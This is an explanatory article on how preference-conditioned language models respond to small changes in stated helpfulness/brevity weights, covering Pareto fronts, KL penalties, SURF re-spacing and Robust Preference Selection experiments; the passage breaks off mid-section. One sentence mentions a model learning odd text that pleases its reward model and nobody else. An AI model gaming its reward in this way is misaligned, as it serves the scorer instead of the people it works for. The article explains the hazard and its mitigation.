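# How stable are preference-aligned language models when the requested preference changes slightly?

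## What a stated preference is, and what would count as instability

Preference alignment is the stage of training that adjusts a language model's answers toward what people want. In its most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit one scoring model to those judgements, then train the language model to earn high scores. A single score can represent only one set of preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, argue that such training tends to fit an average user, and that models trained for helpfulness drift into long-winded answers although many people want short ones. Multi-objective alignment tries to fix this by keeping objectives such as helpfulness, brevity, harmlessness and humour separate and letting each user state how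 much each one matters.

A stated preference is usually a vector w of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to 1. Someone who wants mostly helpful but fairly short answers might ask for w = (0.8, 0.2), or 80% helpful and 20% brief. People don't know their own taste to the percentage point, so the same person could as easily have asked for (0.78, 0.22). If that difference sometimes produced a much worse answer, the control would be close to useless, and the user would have no way of noticing. Testing whether models behave this way first requires a careful definition of "much worse".

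### How the numbers reach the model

The most direct way to state a preference is to write it in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question, along with a short description of each objective. Any user can then change the percentages by editing the text.

Numbers in a prompt can specify levels instead of weights. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses tags that specify a level, such as helpfulness 5, and its training penalises the distance between the requested and delivered levels. A request for levels can be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues give the example of a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words, which may not exist. With weights of 50/50, the model only has to give the best available compromise, which always exists.

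A second approach treats the preference weights as mixing proportions. Developers train one model for helpfulness and another for brevity, then combine them when a request comes in. Rewarded Soups (2023) takes a weighted average of the models' parameters. For an 80/20 request, it adds 0.8 times each parameter of the helpful model to 0.2 times the matching parameter of the brief one. Multi-Objective Decoding (2024) runs both models and mixes their predictions for each next word. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes separately learned directions of change for helpfulness and verbosity. None of these methods trains a model specifically for the 80/20 request.

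The weights can also be used to choose among finished answers. The model writes several candidates, a scorer rates each one on every objective, and the system returns the one that scores best under the user's weights. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this "best-of-n" selection as a baseline. Some methods combine routes. For example, Robust Preference Selection generates answers from several neighbouring preferences, then uses the stated preference to choose among them.

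A jump could arise differently in each route. In a prompt, "79" and "80" are text, and nothing guarantees that a model treats them as close numbers. Mixing changes the parameters smoothly, but that alone does not make the answers change smoothly. When the answer is selected from a fixed set of candidates, the winner can change only at a weighting where two candidates tie.

### Scores, trade-offs and training

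The scorer is usually a reward model, which is trained to give an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the standard method, described by Zhou and colleagues, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores until σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) matches how often people prefer the first, where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores then mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a 2-point lead for the first means about 88%. Wang and colleagues instead fit their reward model to ratings of individual answers, with one output per attribute on a scale of 0 to 100.

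An objective can also be a formula. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, trained models on two objectives, helpfulness and brevity, using mathematics problems. A reward model scored helpfulness. The brevity score was 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − length/256 for a correct one, with length in tokens (the word pieces a model writes), so a correct answer of 128 tokens scored 0.5.

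The weighted score w·r(x, y) multiplies each objective's score by its weight and adds the results. An answer with helpfulness 0.7 and brevity 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 for the 80/20 user. The sum is only meaningful if the objectives share a scale. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, raw helpfulness scores ran from about −25 to 11 and raw brevity scores from 0 to 0.73, a range fifty times narrower, so a 20% weight on brevity would have had almost no effect. Kim and colleagues mapped both scores to roughly 0 to 1 before applying the weights. The meaning of "20% brief" always depends on a scaling choice like this, which users rarely see.

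*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives the standard definition: an outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative improves one objective without worsening another. The Pareto front is the set of such outcomes. Suppose three models average (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7) on helpfulness and brevity. The third scores lower than the second on both, so it is not on the front and no weighting of the two objectives would favor it. The first two are on the front, and which one is preferred depends on the weights.

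Training for a high weighted score has a known hazard. A model can find odd text that pleases the reward model and nobody else. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from where it started. In the form Zhou and colleagues give, training maximises the average of

w·r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength. Say that training for brevity makes some one-line answer a hundred times more likely than before. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6. At β = 0.01, the value Kim and colleagues used for this pair, that answer costs 0.046 points, which a gain in brevity can easily repay. At β = 0.1 it costs 0.46, more than a 20% weight on brevity could ever earn on a 0–1 scale.

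Zhou and colleagues' method produces a separate model for each weighting. A preference-conditioned model avoids this by taking the weighting w as an input alongside the prompt. To train theirs, Wang and colleagues drew five random preferences for each question, generated sixteen answers under each, and kept the one with the highest weighted score. They then fine-tuned the model on that answer, with the preference written into the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation). The same question can appear in the training data with a long answer under "helpfulness only" and a shorter one under a preference that penalises length. Instability is mainly a concern for models of this type, because a single set of parameters has to cover every request.

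### Angles and percentages

Wang and colleagues write a preference as a direction rather than as percentages. With two objectives, the preference is an arrow of length 1 at angle θ, with components (cos θ, sin θ). Dividing each component by the sum of the two gives the weights.

| Angle | Direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | (0.985, 0.174) | about 85/15 |
| 20° | (0.940, 0.342) | about 73/27 |
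| 30° | (0.866, 0.500) | about 63/37 |
| 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | 50/50 |

The 80/20 request corresponds to an angle of about 14°. A one-degree change shifts the weights by roughly 1.7 percentage points near 0° but only 0.9 near 45°, so equal changes in angle do not produce quite equal changes in weight.

The components of a direction add up to more than 1 (to 1.41 at 45°), which inflates the weighted score by the same factor. The factor varies with the angle, so raw scores at 10° and 45° are not comparable, but the ranking of answers under any one preference is unaffected.

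The sign of the weight on the second axis, verbosity, also differs between studies. Wang and colleagues trained on angles from −45° to 0°, where a negative weight on verbosity is a request for brevity. Their example (0.8, −0.6) corresponds to about 57% helpfulness and 43% brevity. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests angles from 10° to 45°, which ask for longer answers.

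### What can go wrong

The most visible failure is a jump in content. Lee and colleagues show their trained model's answers to a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness the model lists game animals, and at 50/50 it gives a similar list plus advice about licences. With all the weight on harmlessness it refuses. Somewhere between 50% and 100% harmlessness the list turns into a refusal, and on either side of that point two nearly identical requests probably get opposite treatment. (The example has only three settings, far apart, so it shows that a switch exists without showing how abrupt it is.)

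An abrupt change in an answer's content does not necessarily harm anyone. At some weighting, two very different answers are equally good, and a well-trained model should switch between them there. The invented numbers below are the weighted scores of three possible answers to one question under two requests that differ by two percentage points.

| Answer (helpfulness, brevity) | Score at 76/24 | Score at 74/26 |
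|---|---|---|
| Full explanation (0.90, 0.20) | 0.732 | 0.718 |
| One-line answer (0.70, 0.80) | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Muddled paragraph (0.55, 0.40) | 0.514 | 0.511 |

A model that gives the full explanation at 76/24 and the one-liner at 74/26 has changed its answer completely. The switch was correct, and the user's weighted score barely changes, from 0.732 to 0.726. If the model instead gives the muddled paragraph at 74/26, the score falls to 0.511, when 0.726 was available. This drop in weighted score is the failure that most deserves to be called instability. The fairest measure of it is the shortfall from the best available answer, here 0.215, because the best achievable score changes with the weights.

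Poor performance across a whole region of preferences is a separate problem from instability. Mao and colleagues define a coverage gap as the set of preferences farther than a chosen distance from every preference used in training. For example, a model trained only on requests between 60% and 100% helpful may handle 30/70 and 29/71 equally badly. Comparing those neighbouring requests would show no instability, although every user in that region gets poor answers. Lee and colleagues add that weak regions can appear inside the trained range, where the objectives are hard to reconcile and training rarely samples.

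The opposite failure is a model that is perfectly stable because it ignores the requested preference and gives everyone the same answer. Guo and colleagues found something like this with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It improved harmlessness, but the level of harmlessness barely changed with the level requested. Lee and colleagues gave the same weight prompts to their trained model and its untrained base, and the trained model's outcomes covered a range four to five times as wide. The base was LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current assistants.

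Any measure of stability therefore needs a companion measure of controllability, the degree to which raising a weight reliably raises the result on that objective. Whether the usual summaries, such as hypervolume (the volume of outcomes that a model's solutions beat) and rank correlation, can measure this is a separate question. A model can also respond to a request and still make errors. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) separates miscalibration, meaning too much or too little change in the requested direction, from side effects, meaning changes nobody asked for, and reports side effects even in strong models. An example of a side effect would be lowering the reading level of a text when asked only to shorten it.

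### Measuring the response to a small change

Local sensitivity is the change in outcome divided by the size of a small change in the preference vector. It depends heavily on which outcome one measures. In the invented table, the weights move by 0.02. When the good model correctly switches to the one-liner, the weighted score changes by 0.006, a sensitivity of 0.3, while helpfulness alone falls by 0.20, a sensitivity of 10. When the bad model switches to the muddled paragraph, the sensitivity of the weighted score is about 11. Measuring only helpfulness would make the two models hard to tell apart.

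Jiang and colleagues use a version of this quantity that they call traversal speed, which is how fast the best outcome moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. They compare the weight to a dial that moves the outcome far along the front at some settings and hardly at all at others. Kim and colleagues give a small example, again from a single prompt. When they asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model set to 50/50 on quality and safety gave nearly the same answer as one set to 0/100, while a setting of about 70/30 gave an answer unlike either extreme.

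An answer's weighted score can change with the preference even if the answer stays the same. The full explanation in the table drops from 0.732 to 0.718 because the user now cares less about what it does well. Mao and colleagues show that if an answer's vector of scores has length at most R, turning the preference by an angle of α radians changes that answer's weighted score by at most Rα. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, a one-degree turn can change the score by at most about 0.025, so a larger drop means the model gave a different answer.

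Even then, the preference may not be the cause. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, so the same prompt with the same preference yields different answers on different tries. This variation is the noise floor, and a change in outcome counts as an effect of the preference only if it clearly exceeds it. If five answers at 80/20 score 0.74, 0.69, 0.72, 0.77 and 0.68, a single answer at 78/22 that scores 0.69 is not evidence of an effect, because it falls within the same range. Similarly, two refusals at one setting and two full answers at the next could be chance, and showing that the refusal rate has changed requires repeated sampling at both settings. Switching the randomness off removes the variation between tries, but a single changed word can still alter the rest of an answer.

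Averaging reduces noise. For one of their tasks, Kim and colleagues scored each model on 400 answers, four for each of 100 prompts. If the variation between answers is independent, the average has a twentieth of the noise of a single answer. But averaging can also hide instability. If every prompt has its own switching point, the average over prompts moves smoothly as the weights change, while each user may still see an abrupt change.

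## How far an ideally trained model moves when the weights change

A perfectly trained model's answers would still change with the weights, in places very quickly. Knowing how quickly helps in judging whether a real model's jumps are due to imperfect training. Suppose that for every request the developers found the exact optimum of the training objective, which is the weighted score minus the KL penalty. With two objectives, a single number w can represent the request, with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second.

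### A prompt with two answers

For any one prompt, the ideal model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( [w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y)] / β ).

An ideally trained model gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's weighted score. The factor grows faster when the penalty strength β is smaller. If one answer's weighted score is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by 7.4 at β = 0.05 and by 1.1 at β = 1.

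Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a helpful one that scores (1, 0) and a brief one that scores (0, 1), and the starting model gives each half the time. The chance of the helpful answer then simplifies to σ((2w − 1)/β), where σ is again the logistic function.

| Weight on helpfulness | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| 45% | 11.9% | 37.8% | 47.5% |
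| 55% | 88.1% | 62.2% | 52.5% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 95.3% | 64.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 69.0% |
| 100% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 73.1% |

At β = 0.05, moving the weight on helpfulness from 45% to 55% raises the chance of the helpful answer from 12% to 88%, while moving it from 80% to 90% changes almost nothing. At β = 1, moving the weight from 45% to 55% raises the chance only from 47.5% to 52.5%. But a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness then still gets the brief answer 27% of the time, so a strong KL penalty makes the model more stable but less controllable.

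With scores between 0 and 1, the swing from 12% to 88% always takes a change of 2β in the weight. That is ten percentage points at β = 0.05, and only two at the β = 0.01 that Kim and colleagues used for helpfulness and brevity. Multiplying both rewards by ten has the same effect on the answers as dividing β by ten, so β is a poor guide to sensitivity unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

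The result also depends on the starting model. If the starting model already gives the helpful answer 90% of the time, the point where the trained model is equally likely to give either answer moves from w = 50% to about 44.5% at β = 0.05. At β = 1 there is no such point, because the helpful answer is more likely at every setting. Even a user who asked only for brevity gets it 77% of the time.

### Speed along the front

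Jiang and colleagues turn this unevenness into a measurable quantity. Let F(w) = (F₁(w), F₂(w)) be the ideal model's average outcome on the two objectives, each with the KL penalty already subtracted. As w goes from 0 to 1, F(w) travels from one end of the Pareto front to the other. Three definitions describe the journey:

- The traversal speed v(w) is the length of the derivative F′(w), or how far the outcome moves per unit of weight.
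- The arc length s(w) is the integral of v from 0 to w, or the distance covered so far.
- The normalised map Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1) is the fraction of the front covered so far.

If Φ(0.4) = 0.1, the first 40% of the weight's range covers only a tenth of the Pareto front, and the remaining 60% covers the other nine tenths.

For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers (a "bandit", in the language of reinforcement learning), Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly:

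v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂).

The variance is over the answers the ideal model gives at weight w. Their proof covers more general problems, but for one prompt the formula follows from two facts. First, differentiating the expression for the ideal model shows that the average of r₁ − r₂ rises with w at the rate Var(r₁ − r₂)/β. F₁ and F₂ include the same KL penalty, which cancels in F₁ − F₂, so this difference rises at the same rate. Second, F(w) maximises the weighted sum, so a small step along the front doesn't change that sum to first order, which means wF₁′ + (1 − w)F₂′ = 0. Solving the two equations gives F₁′ = (1 − w)Var/β and F₂′ = −wVar/β, and the length of the vector (F₁′, F₂′) gives the formula.

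The square root has little effect on the speed, since it only ranges from 0.71 at w = 50% to 1 at w = 0% and w = 100%. Most of the unevenness in speed comes from the variance, which measures how much the model's probability is split between answers that serve different objectives. If every answer has the same balance of helpfulness and brevity, the variance is zero and changing w has no effect on the model. The variance is largest when the probability is split evenly between a very helpful answer and a very brief one. In the two-answer example at β = 0.05, the speed is about 14 at w = 50% and about 0.0004 at w = 80%, a ratio of roughly 35,000.

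As the penalty weakens, the factor 1/β increases the model's maximum rate of change, which occurs near the switch. The rate does not increase everywhere, because a weaker penalty also makes the model favor one response more strongly away from the switch, and the variance there collapses. Lowering β therefore concentrates the same movement in a narrower range of weights.

Equal changes in the weights can move the best answer by very different amounts, even without a switch between two rival answers. In one of Jiang and colleagues' test problems, an answer x can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it scores x on the first objective and 1 − x⁴ on the second. If w is the weight on the first objective and the KL penalty is negligible, the best answer is the cube root of w/(4(1 − w)), up to a maximum of 1. Raising w from 0 to 5% moves the best answer from 0 to 0.24, but raising it from 80% to 100% leaves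 the best answer at 1.

Scaling one of the training objectives can produce the same effect. In another of their toy problems, tripling one objective moves the halfway point of the front from w = 50% to w = 25%, although the available trade-offs stay the same.

### Why the best score cannot jump

Although the outcomes on each objective can change very fast as the weight w changes, the best achievable weighted score after the KL penalty, V(w), cannot. A policy is a complete rule for how often to give each answer. If a fixed policy averages a on the first objective and b on the second, and has a KL penalty of c, its score at weight w is wa + (1 − w)b − c, which is a straight line in w with slope a − b.

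Every policy has such a line, and V(w) is the height of the highest one at w. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upward but never downward, so V is convex. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the same shape for weighted sums in general, with straight pieces joined at corners where the best policy changes. In the two-answer example with no KL penalty, V(w) is the larger of w and 1 − w. It falls from 1 at w = 0 to 0.5 at the corner, w = 50%, then rises back to 1 at w = 100%. The best answer switches completely at the corner, but the best score doesn't jump.

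The slope has a limit as well. Let D be the largest possible difference between the two rewards for one answer, which is 1 if both lie between 0 and 1. Take the policy that is best at w and keep using it at a nearby weight w′. Its score changes by at most D|w′ − w|, and the best policy at w′ does at least as well. So V(w′) is at least V(w) − D|w′ − w|. Swapping the roles of w and w′ gives the other half, and together

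|V(w′) − V(w)| ≤ D|w′ − w|.

The best score, V, is therefore continuous in the weights. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving two percentage points of weight from one objective to the other changes V by at most 0.02. The same argument holds for more than two objectives if |w′ − w| is replaced by the total weight moved between objectives.

A jump in content can therefore be correct behaviour. At β = 0.05, the two-answer model gives the helpful answer 12% of the time at w = 45% and 88% of the time at w = 55%, yet its average weighted score is 0.538 at both. But if the weighted score drops by more than D|w − w′| between w and w′, the model is below the optimum at w′. If it scores S at w and S′ at w′, the shortfall at w′ is at least S − S′ − D|w − w′|, because the model could have kept answering as it did at w. The muddled paragraph in the earlier invented table scored 0.511 at 74/26, two points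 away from a setting where the model scored 0.732, so the shortfall was at least 0.201. The true figure was 0.215. A developer can run this check without knowing the best possible score. The check also applies to sudden rises, which show that the model was below the optimum before the rise.

The guarantee covers the score after subtracting the KL penalty, but users neither see nor care about that penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the helpful answer a hundred times as often as the brief one. At β = 0.05, the ideal model becomes evenly split only at w = 38.5%, where the brief answer already leads by 0.23 in weighted score. As w falls from 43.5% to 33.5%, the user's average score rises from 0.45 to 0.63, faster than the bound seems to allow. The model is still optimal for its training objective because the penalty rises along with the score. A test of a KL-trained model should therefore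 either subtract the penalty or allow the score to change somewhat faster than the bound.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more general versions of these results for reinforcement learning. Xu varies the rewards rather than the weights, but the results still apply because changing the weights changes the combined reward. The best achievable value moves by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. The best policy, however, can change abruptly. Where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only optimal choice.

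Xu also shows that rewarding randomness removes the jump. An entropy bonus of strength α acts like a KL penalty toward a starting model that picks every action equally often. With this bonus, the probability of any set of actions can shift by at most the largest change in reward divided by 2α(1 − γ). In the two-answer example (one step, so γ = 0, and α = 0.05), the bound allows a shift of ten percentage points in probability per percentage point of weight. The exact formula reaches that rate at w = 50%, so the bound can't be tightened there. The bound is much looser for text produced word by word, since γ = 0.99 makes it a hundred times larger. Xu describes the drawback of the bonus as a "blurring" of the output, which is consistent with the 27% of wrong answers at β = 1.

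### What a slightly wrong request costs

People state their weights imprecisely, so they also need to know how much they lose when the model optimises for the wrong ones. Suppose a user's true weight is w* and the stated weight w is off by δ. The model uses the policy that is best at w, so at w it scores at least as well as the policy that is best at w*. Each policy's score is a straight line in the weight, and on a 0–1 scale the slopes of two such lines differ by at most 2. Between w and w*, the second policy can therefore gain at most 2δ on the first, so the user loses at most 2δ, or 0.04 when the stated weight is off by 0.02.

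The worst case occurs with no KL penalty, at the weight where the model switches from one answer to the other. A user whose true weight on helpfulness is 52% but who asks for just under 50% gets the brief answer, worth 0.48 to them, instead of the helpful one, worth 0.52.

A KL penalty further limits the loss from small errors in the weights. The slope of V at w is the ideal model's average of r₁ − r₂, and the second derivative is Var(r₁ − r₂)/β, which is at most 1/β when rewards are on a 0–1 scale. The loss from an error of δ is the gap between V and its tangent line at w, which can't exceed δ²/(2β). At β = 0.05, an error of δ = 0.02 loses at most 0.004, and halving the error cuts that limit to a quarter. This bound is the tighter of the two whenever δ is below 4β.

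Both bounds hold for each prompt separately, since the ideal model optimises each one. They apply to the average over the model's random choices, so a single answer can still score poorly. They are also measured in reward-model scores, so they protect the user only as far as those scores match what the user wants.

### Spacing the settings evenly

Evenly spaced weights are a poor choice for a developer who wants to offer a handful of settings. In the two-answer example at β = 0.05, weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% produce two models that almost always give the brief answer, two that almost always give the helpful one, and one in between. SURF instead uses weights that space the models equally along the front, w = Φ⁻¹(n/N) for n = 0 to N. In this example they are roughly 0, 47.3, 50, 52.7 and 100%, and the chance of the helpful answer rises by about 25 percentage points at each step.

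With real models nobody knows Φ in advance, so SURF estimates it during training:

1. Start with N + 1 evenly spaced weights and train one model briefly at each.
2. Measure each model's average outcome and add up the straight-line distances between neighbours.
3. Draw a smooth increasing curve through the running totals and divide by the final total to get an estimate of Φ.
4. Move the old estimate part of the way toward the new one (30% of the way in the main experiments), so that one noisy measurement can't throw the weights around.
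5. Read off the new weights, continue training each model from where it stopped, and repeat.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in Φ shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of segments. Doubling N therefore cuts the floor to about a quarter. The proof assumes two objectives, a unique optimum at every weight, and a speed that never falls to zero.

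Their language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts in 16 to 32 tokens. One reward model scored the summary's quality and another its faithfulness to the post. Training used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with β = 0.05 and N = 5, so each method produced six models. All began from a shared model trained for ten epochs with the two rewards weighted equally. The baseline then trained for 12 more epochs at weights of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. SURF started from the baseline's models after five of those epochs and used the other seven to adjust the four middle weights. A third method merged the two end models in the requested proportions.

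Two of the measures describe how evenly the outcomes are spaced. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the steps between neighbouring outcomes divided by the mean step, and the gap ratio is the longest step divided by the shortest. If all steps are equal, the coefficient of variation is 0 and the gap ratio is 1.

| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
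|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced weights | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 5.89 ± 1.15 |
| SURF | 4.03 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.17 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |
| Merged models | 0.75 ± 0.30 | 1.69 ± 0.26 | 161.20 ± 15.27 |

All three methods share the same two end models, so they differ only in the four models in between. With evenly spaced weights, the outcome moved about six times as far over one fifth of the weight range as over another. The merged models moved far more unevenly. Their coefficient of variation was 1.69, which is what one would get if a single step covered nearly nine tenths of the total distance; the maximum for five steps is 2. Leaving the KL penalty out of the outcomes barely changes the gap ratios, which become 6.0, 2.9 and 160.

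The evidence for SURF is weaker than it looks from the averages. The ± figures measure variation across ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts, all from the training data, not across repeated training runs, so we can't tell from them whether a second run would give the same ranking. The hypervolume advantage of 0.27 is also smaller than the spread between batches.

The gap ratio of 2.93 ± 5.35 is especially hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues attribute the spread to the small batches, in which a few unusually short or long steps can change the ratio a lot. The measure does have this weakness. Shrinking one of five equal steps to a tenth of its length raises the gap ratio from 1 to 10, but the coefficient of variation only to 0.44. But small batches don't fully explain the figure. A gap ratio can't be below 1, so ten values with that mean and standard deviation would have to include one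 above 16 and nine averaging less than 1.5. Nine batches with such even steps don't fit the reported coefficient of variation. Perhaps the 2.93 comes from outcomes pooled over all the batches, and only the 5.35 comes from the separate batches. The coefficient of variation, which falls from 0.65 to 0.30, is better evidence that SURF evened out the steps.

The baseline's ratio of 5.9 is also far below the ratio of more than 100,000 that the same six weights and the same β would give in the two-answer example. The preferred answer probably switches at different weights for different posts, which smooths the average, and a dozen epochs of PPO may leave the model well short of the ideal one. Because the settings were 20 points apart, the experiment couldn't have detected a sharp change between, say, 50% and 52%.

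### What re-spacing leaves alone

SURF evens out only the average over prompts, which can already be smooth even when the model's behavior on individual prompts switches abruptly. If the points where it switches are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across prompts, Φ(w) is close to w and SURF leaves the weights unchanged.

Evenly spaced outcomes can also be poor ones. Jiang and colleagues tested the same methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game that trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach. Evenly spaced weights gave a gap ratio of 17, and SURF reduced it to 1.45. Merging gave the most even spacing, with a ratio of 1.04, but its outcomes lay off the front, and its hypervolume was about a fifth lower than SURF's. SURF could also space poor outcomes evenly. A badly trained model at one weight lengthens the measured path, so SURF places more settings near that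 weight. It does not check for a drop in weighted score.

Some good answers can't be reached however closely the weights are spaced. Suppose we add a compromise that scores (0.45, 0.45) to the two-answer example. Neither of the other answers beats it on both objectives, so it is Pareto optimal among single answers. But its weighted score is 0.45 at every weight, and one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit to make the same point about deterministic policies. A KL penalty helps only a little. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the compromise never gets more than a 16% chance at β = 0.05. A coin flip between the extremes averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the compromise on both objectives, but a user who reads one answer still gets one of the extremes.

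Reaching such answers requires a different way of combining the objectives. The weighted Tchebycheff method sets an ideal score for each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimises the largest result. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.275 for the compromise and 0.5 for either extreme, so the method selects the compromise. Jiang and colleagues tried 16 weights on two test problems whose fronts have such a dent. Weighted sums found only the two end points, while the Tchebycheff method found 16 distinct outcomes. Adding SURF to the Tchebycheff method lowered the gap ratios from 1.7 and 1.9 to 1.0.

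Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of the same idea to prevent the jumps. With weighted sums and no KL penalty, every mixture of the two original answers ties at w = 50%, so the optimum isn't unique and the outcome can jump from one end to the other. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that the smoothed method has exactly one best average outcome at each weighting, and that this outcome moves by at most a constant times the change in the weights, as long as every weight stays above some fixed minimum. In the two-answer example, with very little smoothing, the chance of the helpful answer equals w. The paper's experiments are on simulated control tasks, not language models.

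That dial is perfectly even, but its settings are no longer the weights on helpfulness and brevity. For a user who literally values the two at 80/20, the helpful answer is worth 0.8 and the brief one 0.2. Optimizing the weighted sum produces the helpful answer nearly every time, while the even dial produces it 80% of the time, for an average value of 0.68. SURF has the same effect if the developers treat "80" as a position along the front, because that position corresponds to weights of about 53/47. A re-spaced dial suits users who adjust it until the answers look right, but the uneven dial is better for users who mean the percentages literally.

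## An experiment that samples answers from neighbouring preferences

An ideally trained model would find the best compromise for every request, but a real model learns from a limited set of requests and may do badly on others. Mao and colleagues propose a remedy that takes little compute, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), which gives the model several requests with slightly different preferences and keeps the answer that best suits the original request. Their main test model came from Wang and colleagues, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing which preferences it was trained on.

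### The training behind Directional Preference Alignment

Wang and colleagues call their method Directional Preference Alignment (DPA). They trained its reward model, a version of the open seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, on two collections of rated answers. In HelpSteer, people rated 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The reward model predicts ten ratings, five per collection. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer verbosity rating as their verbosity score and averaged the UltraFeedback ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following to get their helpfulness score.

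Wang and colleagues then trained the language model on its own best answers, keeping one of sixteen for each question and direction. They ran four rounds. Each round restarted from the same base model and switched to the other half of the prompts, so the model writing the answers had never trained on those questions. To keep the model from losing general skills, they included original UltraFeedback answers as about 15% of the training data. The first round needed a model that could already respond to preferences, so they trained one with SteerLM, an earlier method in which users request exact scores.

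DPA writes a direction into the system prompt as two whole numbers. At −15° the cosine and sine are 0.97 and −0.26, so the objective to maximise in the prompt is "helpfulness*97 + verbosity*-26". RLHFlow, the project that published the trained model, suggests keeping the helpfulness weight at 71 or above, which allows any angle from −45° to 45°.

The training angles were spread evenly from −45° to 0°, which is only half of that range. Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward length, because helpful answers already tend to be long and training for helpfulness makes them longer, so the model never trained on a request for extra length.

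Within that range, the training seems to have worked. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the reward model rated DPA's answers as a better trade-off between helpfulness and length than those of a DPO model built from the same starting point. GPT-4-turbo, the judge in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, rated the two models about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo favour different answers, and that DPA had learned to produce only the kind the reward model favours. RPS also uses this reward model to pick answers, but uses a different judge for the final evaluation.

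### How RPS chooses an answer

Mao and colleagues argue that coverage gaps arise because training data mostly reflects common preferences, and that a model's answers get worse as requests become more unusual. A slightly more ordinary request might then produce a better answer, even by the standards of the person who made the unusual one. Retraining on the missing preferences would be a more direct fix, but it costs more. RPS leaves the model alone and works as follows:

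1. Choose five directions within 30° of the user's direction.
2. Generate one answer to the user's question under each of the five.
3. Score all five answers with the reward model, using the user's original weights.
4. Return the answer with the highest score.

For a user at 45°, who weights helpfulness and verbosity equally, the neighbours can lie anywhere from 15° to 75°, or from a 79/21 percent split to a 21/79 percent split. The algorithm keeps the five candidates closest to the target, so their actual spread depends on how widely the candidates are spaced.

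Mao and colleagues describe a way to extend the method to more objectives by turning the target slightly both ways along each independent direction. This takes 2(d − 1) neighbours for d objectives, or only 18 for ten. They point out that the geometry doesn't guarantee that any of those neighbours gives better answers.

Mao and colleagues tested each of three models on three sets of prompts. Besides the DPA model, they used Zephyr-7B-Beta, which was trained with DPO, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was trained on example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, 503 from HelpSteer and 518 from its successor, HelpSteer2. All three models received the weights in a shortened version of DPA's system prompt, although only the DPA model had trained on such weights.

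The eight target directions ran from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°, so all of them lie outside DPA's training range.

The baseline also generated five answers, but all under the target direction, and kept the one that scored best on it. This makes the comparison fair in computing time, and in a timing test of 1,000 answers per method, both took 4.67 hours. Both methods require five times as much computation as generating the single answer that most users get.

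GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the two winning answers, presented in random order. Its prompt included the user's two weights and instructions to choose the better-aligned answer or declare a tie. Under these instructions, wrong, unsafe or misleading content should lose regardless of its length, so the judge was not simply applying the weighted score.

### Win rates from three kinds of judge

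RPS won more than half the time in all 72 combinations of model, dataset and direction, but the size of its advantage varied widely. The table gives its lowest and highest win rates, along with those from a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given the same instructions.

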